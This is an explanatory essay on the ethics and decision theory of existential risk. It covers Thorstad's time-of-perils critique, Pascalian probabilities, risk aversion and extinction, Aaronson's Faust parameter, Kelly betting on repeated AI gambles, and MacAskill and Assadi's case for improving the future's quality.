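If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a one-in-70,000 chance of surviving it, so the safe era that follows adds little to the total. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

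Reducing risk now is also worth much less if later safety is interrupted, even rarely. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% per century but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred. The future after this century is then worth only about 480v instead of 9,999v, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 5v.

### Reasons to think the danger will pass

Pessimists usually say the risk is high because people have invented very destructive technologies. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, which seems to be a reason to expect more risk later. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain what will change.

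Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. *High risk, low reward* objects that neither gives much detail, and examines two of the virtues Ord mentions, unity and patience. A more united humanity would care about everyone's survival, whereas a single country cares mainly about its own people. But Thorstad estimates that for a country with 5% of the world's population, unity would make existential risk at most twenty times more important. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. More patient governments would give future generations more weight, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. The calculation about unity is rather artificial because it ignores that a world government could also end arms races, which are themselves dangerous. Still, it is hard to see how either change would reduce risk several thousandfold.

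The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument with a 2020 model in which an economy divides its workers between producing consumer goods, which raises existential risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose by dying, so they shift labour and research towards safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises and then falls exponentially towards zero, which gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

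Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption causes most of the risk. Engineered pandemics and dangerous AI come from advances in technology, and safety research depends on technology too. Aschenbrenner also describes what a society would do if it allocated its resources optimally, but real countries have a reason to let others pay for protecting the world, and pessimists themselves complain that governments spend far too little on it.

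Space settlement would protect humanity from a disaster confined to one planet. It would help most against natural disasters, but Ord thinks these have only about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, compared with one in six for all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence, or terrorists capable of infecting everyone on Earth. One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a blog post presenting his argument, replied online that an engineered disease would be much harder to spread in a Martian settlement, which would have airlocks, close monitoring and possibly some warning. This seems right for accidents and for attackers who do not specifically target the colony.

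Advanced AI might end the danger, for instance by helping a world authority to prevent wars and detect new weapons. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions for a single paper. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a stable, safe state is more than 50% likely if civilisation survives the next few centuries. He expected cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological attacks, well-aligned AI to block dangerous AI, and automated policing to enforce treaties for billions of years. These are predictions about technologies that nobody has built, and automated policing could also keep a tyranny in power. Still, unlike general hopes about wisdom, they describe a way for the risk to fall very far.

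Another participant argued that the risk cannot always have been 20% per century, because people have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. If it is that high now, it has jumped recently, and it could either stay high or come down again. He saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. A critic answered that Thorstad doubts only that the risk will fall quickly to a very low level and stay there, not that it will eventually fall.

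### Three alleged errors

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. The first error he alleges is confusing *cumulative risk*, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in a long period, with the risk in each century. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting through Bostrom's billion years requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than 20%. Thorstad therefore argues that the reduction in cumulative risk that Bostrom presents as minute requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

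Ord replied in the online discussion of Thorstad's paper that the safety programme does not have to bring about this long period of low risk, as long as there is some chance that it will happen anyway. Suppose that chance is one in a million if humanity survives this century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then raises the chance of lasting a billion years by 0.01 × 0.000001, which is Bostrom's 10⁻⁸. So Ord is right that Bostrom's arithmetic is correct. But cutting risk by a whole percentage point is much harder than cutting it by a millionth of one, and readers of Bostrom's sentence could easily miss the difference.

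Thorstad's second objection is that the estimates ignore background risk, the existential risk that remains from all other sources after one risk is reduced. In Bostrom's scenario, each century contains about a billion lives. With a constant 20% risk per century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10⁹, or 5 × 10⁹ if humanity survives this century. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹, or 50 lives, instead of 100 million. With a constant risk of 0.1% per century, the same cut would be worth 10,000 lives.

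Both corrections also apply to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biological programme. With a 20% background risk, their most favourable model was still competitive with malaria nets. But if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, which Thorstad thinks is more realistic, that model gives a cost of $250 to $1,000 per year of life, well above his benchmark of $100. The other two models give at least $35,000. Thorstad adds in a footnote that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the danger and the length of the future separately and then multiply them, although a more dangerous future is likely to be shorter. Ord wished Thorstad had developed this point.

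The third alleged error is to assume, as many estimates do, that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the number is still falling. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without any catastrophe. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is more than 300,000 times larger. Thorstad notes that increasing births might then matter at least as much as preventing extinction, for those who think it good to create more happy people.

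Thorstad makes the same point about space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled humanity expanding at a tenth of the speed of light and compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. Preventing extinction had the higher expected value if the later risk stayed below about 1.3% per century. That limit drops to about 0.15% if, as Thorstad assumes, settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to the next star.

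Ord doubts that anyone should project present birth rates millions of years ahead. He would add permanent population decline to the list of scenarios, but he does not think it would change the expected number of lives much. A 1% chance of 10¹⁶ future lives, for example, still makes the expected number at least 10¹⁴. He also objects to the word "mistakes" because Thorstad mostly disputes assumptions about the facts, which is a fair description of the second and third complaints.

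### One-off dangers and uncertain risks

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, argues that assuming a constant risk misrepresents some of the most important dangers. Asteroids and nuclear war threaten people for as long as the asteroids and weapons exist. But humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, or never if such AI is impossible. Suppose that 19 percentage points of this century's 20% risk come from a one-off danger and the remaining point recurs every century. Survivors can then expect a future worth 99v, and cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 1v, twenty times its value under a constant 20% risk. For that cut to be worth 100v, the recurring risk must also fall to 0.01%. New technologies could also bring a series of one-off dangers, which would have much the same effect as a recurring one.

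The essay also argues that common estimates of background risk may be too high. At the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at least ten times lower, and at 0.01% a year the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the yearly risks first would give only 0.4%. The results differ because humanity probably dies out early if the higher figure is correct, so most of the chance of a long future comes from the lower one. For the same reason, every century humanity survives is some evidence that the risk was low all along.

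This makes the future more valuable, but it does not always make safety work more valuable. In the simple model, a relative cut of f in this century's risk is worth fv at every level of risk, so uncertainty about the level does not change its value. A participant in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* warned against combining the high present risk of worlds that stay dangerous with the long future of worlds that were never very dangerous. Lower background risk does raise the value of removing a danger of known size. Removing a one-in-10,000 danger this century is worth 0.0005v if the total risk is 20% per century and 0.1v if it is 0.1%. But safety work can have the very large values alongside a high risk today only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

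### How likely the hypothesis has to be

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false". The later version of the paper says more cautiously that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell answers that neither verdict is enough to dismiss the hypothesis. If there is a 1% chance that the simplest version above is true, and risk otherwise stays at 20%, a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 100v + 0.99 × 0.05v, or about 1.05v, which is 21 times its value without the hypothesis. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though only as a subjective judgement. At 10%, the cut is worth about 10v.

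Thorstad responded in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that people should not assign such probabilities without evidence. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator torturing everybody for a very long time, and most such scenarios deserve a negligible probability. He also argues that the hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will stay that low without exception for perhaps a million years or longer. He does not find it obvious that the combination has a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000.

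Yetter-Chappell objected that he had offered the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the reign of Carol. He has the better argument on the second point, because people want to avoid extinction and will work to prevent it, whereas nobody is working towards Carol's dictatorship. But this shows only that the time of perils is more likely than an absurd hypothesis, and how likely it is matters. In the example with a later risk of 0.01%, if the probability of the time of perils is below about one in 2,000, that hypothesis adds less to the value of safety now than the constant-risk case does.

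Thorstad's other objection is that defenders of astronomical stakes make this move repeatedly. They may assign a small probability to lasting safety, another to an immense population, and another to the moral theory on which all those lives count. If each probability is 1% and they are independent, the chance that all three assumptions are right is one in a million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that still leaves 10 billion expected lives, but only if we are willing to multiply a very small probability by a very large number.

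## Tiny probabilities, repeated gambles and caution

Häggström uses this kind of multiplication to get 8,000 expected deaths from releasing an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people instead of the 8 billion alive now raises the figure to 10 billion. Häggström declines to call the release wrong based on such a calculation alone, or to say how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

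He hesitates because the calculation resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything on Earth. Some of Bostrom's larger population estimates, which assume space settlement or minds running on computers, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Crossing a street may carry a greater risk than that, so anyone who took these figures literally would have to avoid almost all ordinary activities.

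The figure of 8,000 can also be misleading. If 8 billion people each ran a separate one-in-a-million risk of dying, about 8,000 of them would almost certainly die. The AI model would almost certainly kill nobody, but if it did kill, it would kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but someone might reasonably judge the two cases differently, and might even think the AI model is worse because nobody would be left to recover.

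A probability of one in a million may not be small enough to cause much trouble for expected-value reasoning, though. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of that size. Lewis is more suspicious of someone who treats a 10⁻²⁰ chance of gaining 10⁴⁰ units of value as equal to a certain gain of 10²⁰. On this view, Häggström's 8,000 deaths are a matter for ordinary safety engineering, and only the calculations with 10⁻³⁰ are Pascalian. That seems to describe accurately what people do, but it is hard to say where between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³⁰ multiplying probability by value stops being acceptable, and why.

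### Recklessness, timidity and transitivity

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard that is with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years and has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps making offers that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like a good deal. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

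Someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first is *reckless*. They will give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough finite gain. Other philosophers call this fanaticism. Someone who refuses one of the exchanges on principle is *timid*. They think that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The only other option is to accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first, which requires rejecting *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

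Recklessness has odd results even apart from the devil's offer. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. A reckless player would give back any prize they had won, however large, for another try. Beckstead and Thomas prove that all reckless views, including those that reject expected value, face a version of this problem.

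A reckless person is also likely to become obsessed with infinite gains. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that nobody can ever create infinite value. It could use its resources to build an excellent but finite utopia. If its members were reckless, they would probably devote nearly all of those resources to seeking a way to create infinite value, and would continue as long as they had any doubt that they would fail.

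The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Such a limit makes the value of helping people depend on unrelated events. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe may already be close to the limit, and then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value.

Timidity about saving lives is also hard to defend. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a fault that lets it save only 999. Each further redesign saves ten times as many people if the machine works properly and one fewer if the fault occurs. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to prefer the original machine, even though each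 redesign looks like a clear improvement on the last.

In Häggström's example, the stakes are finite and fairly easy to grasp. Anyone who limits how bad an outcome can be in order to judge the AI model less bad than 8,000 certain deaths must hold that killing 8 billion people is less than a million times as bad as killing 8,000. Beckstead and Thomas find such limits especially implausible for bad outcomes, since an extra year of suffering seems to matter no less when many others have already suffered.

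Giving up transitivity is no easier. A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they had at the start, but less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think their results are a fair reason to take rejecting it more seriously. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats decision theory as a tool that people can put aside when it leads to paradox, just as they did without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for someone facing the devil in the thought experiment, but a government still has to decide which real risks are too strange to assess with decision theory.

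Choosing a moderate theory may not be enough to avoid recklessness. Suppose someone is unsure which moral theory is right and so averages the theories, weighting each by how much they believe it. If one theory puts no limit on value, the average has no limit either, however little weight that theory has. Beckstead and Thomas show that this person's preferences must then be reckless. They add that one could treat the result as an objection to averaging moral theories this way.

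### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler response is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and writers on risk regulation call it the *de minimis* principle. It would let Häggström ignore the tiny chance that crossing the street affects whether the world ends.

But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. A person might have a 50% chance of ten more happy years, which is well above any sensible threshold. Those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, however, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignored every outcome that unlikely would see no reason to want the ten years.

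Beckstead and Thomas repair the principle by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This solves the problem of description, but the threshold still produces strange judgements. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, people must still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one, unless value has a limit.

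The main objection concerns which risks to combine before comparing them with the threshold. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that the principle either requires people to ignore risks they should not ignore, including a person's certain death, or is impossible for ordinary people to use. Suppose someone is certain to die from one of ten million equally likely causes, and the threshold is one in a million. If the threshold applies to each cause separately, every cause falls below it and must be ignored. If it applies to the total of all risks, somebody has to find and add up every one, and nobody has the information to do that.

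According to *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), Terje Aven and Roger Seif have defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in ...". It probably is useful for saving time, because no regulator can investigate everything, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether to allow a risk of extinction. With a threshold of one in a million, a company could divide a dangerous project into a thousand steps, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone. Every step would fall below the threshold, although the whole project would carry a risk of about one in 2,000.

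### When risk aversion counts against survival

People can also depart from expected value by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that this can weaken the case for preventing extinction, because the worst outcome may be a long future full of misery, which extinction would prevent. Unlike the s-risk arguments, Pettigrew's does not need to assume that suffering matters more than happiness.

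He starts with a birdwatcher who can visit one of two nature reserves. At the first, she is sure to see 49 new species. At the second, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. Yet choosing the first seems perfectly rational.

Pettigrew uses *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this choice. The calculation starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by an adjusted probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person adjusts the probabilities downwards, for instance by squaring them. The birdwatcher's 50% chance then counts as 25%, so the second reserve is worth only 25 species to her.

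Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, show with an example how the same rule can favour extinction. In the example, humanity's survival has a 70% chance of leading to a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a dystopia worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 70 − 30 = 40. With squared probabilities, the calculation starts with the dystopia's value of −100 and adds 0.7² (0.49) times the 200-point gain from dystopia to utopia. This gives survival a value of −2, slightly worse than extinction.

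Pettigrew makes much more optimistic assumptions about the future in his own model, but the argument still works. He assumes that a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one (one in 100,000 compared with one in 10 million) and that the miserable future would be as bad as the happy one would be good. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1%, and most of the remaining probability goes to a middling future. A donor can give to a charity that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 or to one that raises the risk by the same amount by working for a peaceful end to humanity.

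The charity that lowers the risk has far higher expected value. Pettigrew then raises the probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is milder than squaring them. The happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's rises to about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future, though less likely, now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, so the calculation favours the charity that hastens extinction.

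In a second argument, Pettigrew extends this conclusion to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines eight mountaineers roped together, whose leader must decide alone whether to go on. A fall would badly injure them all. Five would accept the danger and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that people choosing for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, he suggests that everyone may have to choose as if they were risk-averse too. But he does not tell anyone to donate to the second charity, and says he does not know what to conclude. He hopes the argument will make people think harder about attitudes to risk.

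The main reply is that someone who fears a miserable future should try to prevent the misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from a miserable future to a good one than to shift the same amount to extinction. In their example, moving 10 percentage points from dystopia to extinction raises the result from −2 to 13, but moving them to utopia raises it to 28. Working against tyranny or factory farming would also help people and animals alive now. Peaceful, voluntary extinction would need everybody's cooperation, which nobody could obtain, and violent attempts to cause extinction could make a miserable future more likely.

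Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that the mountaineers support the second argument. They suggest that the leader should turn back because she would otherwise expose the others to serious harm without their consent. The need for consent would explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient generally is. Decisions about the far future also affect which people will exist, so they may affect how cautious those people are. There may then be no fixed set of attitudes to take into account.

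These replies are strong objections to working for extinction, but weaker objections to the more modest claim that risk aversion can make survival less attractive. That claim is still sensitive to the numbers assumed. In the 70–30 example, survival becomes better than extinction once the chance of utopia passes about 71%. In Pettigrew's model, with probabilities raised to the power of 1.5, the result reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable.

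### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a gamble with a much higher chance of disaster. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name comes from the scholar in German legend who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson wrote that his own Faust parameter might be as high as 2%.

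Aaronson's main reason was curiosity. He hoped that later AI systems might explain consciousness, find the quantum theory of gravity, or prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He also worried that too much caution could do harm. He thought that activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, believing they were protecting the world, had made climate change worse by increasing dependence on fossil fuels. And he wanted to see whether AI could help with other crises, including climate change and war.

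Some readers took the 2% as a forecast, but Aaronson denied the next month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that it was one. He then separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it was about as likely, or even more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2% even without AI. So he favoured continuing AI research, with extreme caution.

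Häggström describes the Faust parameter more broadly, as the risk of extinction below which someone sees no sufficient reason to halt AI development. The two versions can lead to different decisions. Aaronson's original 2% is the risk he would accept to learn the answers to all the great questions at once. A new AI model may bring only slightly better answers than the previous one, and someone who would accept a 2% risk for all the answers need not accept it for that small improvement.

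### How repeated risks add up

If people applied a 2% limit to each AI release separately, the total risk over 35 releases could reach about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total to 2%, they could accept only about 0.06% per release.

| Risk per gamble | Gambles needed for at least an even chance of extinction | Chance of extinction after 100 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 99.997% |
| 2% | 35 | 87% |
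| 0.1% | 693 | 9.5% |
| One in a million | 693,147 | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the gambles are independent, and some are not. The physicists at the first atomic bomb test were unsure whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The answer was a fixed fact of nature, so once they had survived one explosion, they had little reason to fear an identical one. Similarly, if 35 AI releases all depended in the same way on one unknown fact, and there was a 2% chance that this fact made them fatal, the total risk would be 2% instead of 51%. But each new AI model is meant to do things that earlier ones could not, so surviving one release is weaker evidence that the next is safe than it would be for identical bombs.

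### Never staking everything

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He agreed that opposition to nuclear power had done more harm than good, but argued that a technology that could destroy the world calls for a different betting strategy. He took that strategy from the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for how much of their money gamblers should stake when they can bet repeatedly.

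Alexander imagines a gambler who starts with $1,000 and predicts coin tosses correctly 75% of the time. A correct guess doubles the stake and a wrong one loses it, so each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average. Staking everything every time gives the highest expected wealth, about $7,600 after five tosses. By then, however, the gambler has a 76% chance of having nothing, and after 50 tosses the chance of having any money left is about one in 1.8 million. The expected wealth comes entirely from the tiny chance of winning every toss.

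The Kelly criterion recommends that the gambler stake half their money on each guess. A gambler who does this with $1,000 has $1,687.50 after three correct guesses and one wrong one, whereas a gambler who stakes everything is ruined by a single mistake. Alexander thinks humanity should treat technology the same way. It can try ten inventions like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, because it can recover from the failures and keep the benefits of the successes. But if it tries ten inventions that each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, its chance of survival is one in 1,024.

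This is a good argument against judging a repeated gamble by its average result, but it does not establish what level of risk is acceptable. The Kelly criterion maximises the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money, and any repeated chance of losing everything eventually ends that growth. Applied literally to human survival, the criterion would forbid risks of 10⁻³⁰ as firmly as risks of 50%. Alexander does not go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination carried a minute risk of creating a disease that killed everyone, and he finds it depressing to imagine a world that never builds AI and dies of something else a century or two later.

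The Kelly criterion won't persuade someone who wants to maximise expected value either. Suppose a society can repeatedly make its whole future 1% more valuable in return for a 0.9% risk of extinction. Each time, the expected value rises slightly, because 1.01 × 0.991 is about 1.0009, so the society accepts. After 1,000 such decisions, the expected value is about 2.5 times its starting level, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 8,400. A society could therefore cause its own extinction without miscalculating or accepting any single risk as high as 1%.

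If there is a limit to how valuable the future can be, the society will eventually stop gambling, but it may stop too late. If the limit is ten times the starting value, the society can take about 230 of these gambles before reaching it, and by then its chance of survival is about one in eight. To stop earlier, its members would have to give survival more weight than it has in the expected-value calculation, or set a limit on their total risk before the first gamble.

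### Does any accepted risk lead to extinction?

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no risk of extinction is acceptable. If people accept one such risk for its benefits, they will later find equally good reasons to accept others, and repeated risks make extinction almost certain. They might promise to stop later but keep postponing it. The essay concludes that people must refuse such risks now. It compares continuing to accept them to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million.

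The conclusion holds if the risk never falls below some fixed level and the gambles continue forever. Even then, extinction may be far off. At a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving the gambles for 69 million years, and natural dangers might end it sooner.

If the risks shrink quickly enough, extinction never becomes close to certain. Suppose the first gamble has a 2% risk, the next 1%, the next 0.5%, and the risk keeps halving forever. The risks add up to 4%, and humanity has about a 96% chance of surviving the whole series. In general, if every risk is below 100%, humanity has some chance of surviving infinitely many independent gambles exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

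Extinction can still be certain in the long run even if the risk from each gamble falls towards zero. This happens if the risks are 2%, then half of 2%, then a third of 2%, and so on, because their sum grows without limit. The sum grows so slowly, though, that the chance of extinction reaches 50% only after about 600 trillion gambles. Whether real risks would shrink quickly enough to avoid this depends on what people learn from each gamble and how much they spend on safety.

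A single gamble may also remove the need for others. One reader of *On extinction risk over time and AI* replied that AI developers hope success will bring lasting safety, rather than being one more draw from an urn that contains extinction. This is a version of the time-of-perils hypothesis. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, and a new technology would end that danger for good but has a 10% chance of killing everyone when people first use it. Using it gives humanity a 90% chance of survival, while the chance of surviving without it drops below 90% after eleven centuries and keeps falling.

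This can justify taking the gamble eventually without justifying it today. If a century of research would cut the technology's risk from 10% to 5%, waiting would give a 94% chance of survival (0.99 × 0.95), compared with 90% for going ahead immediately. The same reader thought anything other than advanced AI was extremely unlikely to cause literal extinction in the foreseeable future, and so favoured working towards a worldwide pause of at least several decades. A single laboratory may not have that choice, because its rivals could go ahead while it waits.

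According to the essay, people may accept a risk of extinction if doing so lowers the total risk, for instance because AI helps prevent nuclear war, or if it avoids something worse than extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship. A permanent dictatorship is also an existential catastrophe, so an action that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction and removes two points from the risk of dictatorship lowers existential risk overall. Whether the action is worth taking still depends on how bad life under the dictatorship would be compared with no life at all.

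## Making the future better instead of more likely

A permanent world dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of humanity's potential, so a permanent government that made the future 5% worse would not count. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, therefore gives no weight to preventing such a government.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, raised this problem while agreeing that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom had argued that safety is worth more than faster progress. Beckstead proposed another alternative, trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how the world develops. Existential catastrophes are extreme examples. His smaller examples include the rise of Christianity and the US Constitution, which could easily have been written differently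 and is now hard to alter. He saw no good argument that preventing catastrophes does more for the far future than other trajectory changes.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed the objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They address people who accept strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Their objection therefore doesn't depend on caring less about future people than Bostrom does.

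### Survival and quality

MacAskill and Assadi compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If a future with a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the whole future is P × K. The action's overall impact is then PxKx − PbKb, which can be rewritten as

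overall impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 100 if it does. Raising the chance to 81% gains 0.01 × 100, or 1. Keeping the chance at 80% and raising the value to 101.25 gains 0.8 × 1.25, which is also 1.

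The future's quality may have much more room for improvement than its probability. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity survives will on average achieve 5% to 10% of the best possible value. At 10%, and with the same 80% chance of survival, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Removing all existential risk would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of the surviving future would raise it to 16%. This calculation doesn't account for which change is easier to make. The estimate is also uncertain, since MacAskill first put it below 1%, then close to 10%, before lowering it slightly.

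### A world government that prevents extinction

In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. Governments must decide whether to form a strong world government, which would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times.

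If the future without the world government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, but following maxipok would still mean choosing it because it makes survival more likely. On these numbers, even someone who cares only about the long-term future should accept the higher risk of extinction, so reducing that risk cannot have overriding priority.

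The two terms cancel if the initial risk is 5%, and above that the world government is worth having. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how large people think the risk is. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill guessed that there was a 1% to 5% chance that events this century would irreversibly end intelligent life from Earth. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, put the chance of AI destroying all life on Earth this century at about 90% unless governments enforced a worldwide ban on superintelligence. If a world government could remove all of that risk, it would be worth having even if it made the future 40% worse.

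Other dangers do not affect the choice if they are equally likely with or without the world government. If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving them, both terms halve and the result is still negative. But the result depends on the bioterrorism risk lasting only a century. Suppose the risk returned at 1% in every later century and the world government prevented it each time. If humanity could otherwise last ten equally good centuries, it could expect about 9.47 of them without the world government. With the world government, it would get all ten at 95% of their value, which is equivalent to 9.5 centuries at full value. The world government would be slightly better, and its advantage would grow with every further century.

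### Futures in two clusters

Bostrom replied to Beckstead by email that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He accepted that the concept would be "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices" if futures instead vary continuously over a wide range. He added that extinction fits the sharp division well, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time.

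MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy*: whatever people do now, the future will almost certainly have either very little value or something close to a particular high value. For example, a slightly authoritarian world government would probably either recover most of the lost value or lose nearly everything. They also grant that people can change the probability of a low-value future, and that differences within each group of futures are tiny compared with the gap between the groups. Trajectory impact would then be small, and any action that did nearly the most good would also do nearly the most to reduce existential risk.

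### Convergence on good values

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that good societies may keep improving. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in case they proved persuasive. Evolutionary pressure would not necessarily push every society in the same direction either, since future people could understand it and cooperate to resist it.

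Another argument for convergence relies on wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. Each extra unit of x adds less satisfaction than the one before, but each extra unit of y adds about the same amount. Someone with enormous wealth would then spend almost all of it on moral causes, even if they cared about morality only a little.

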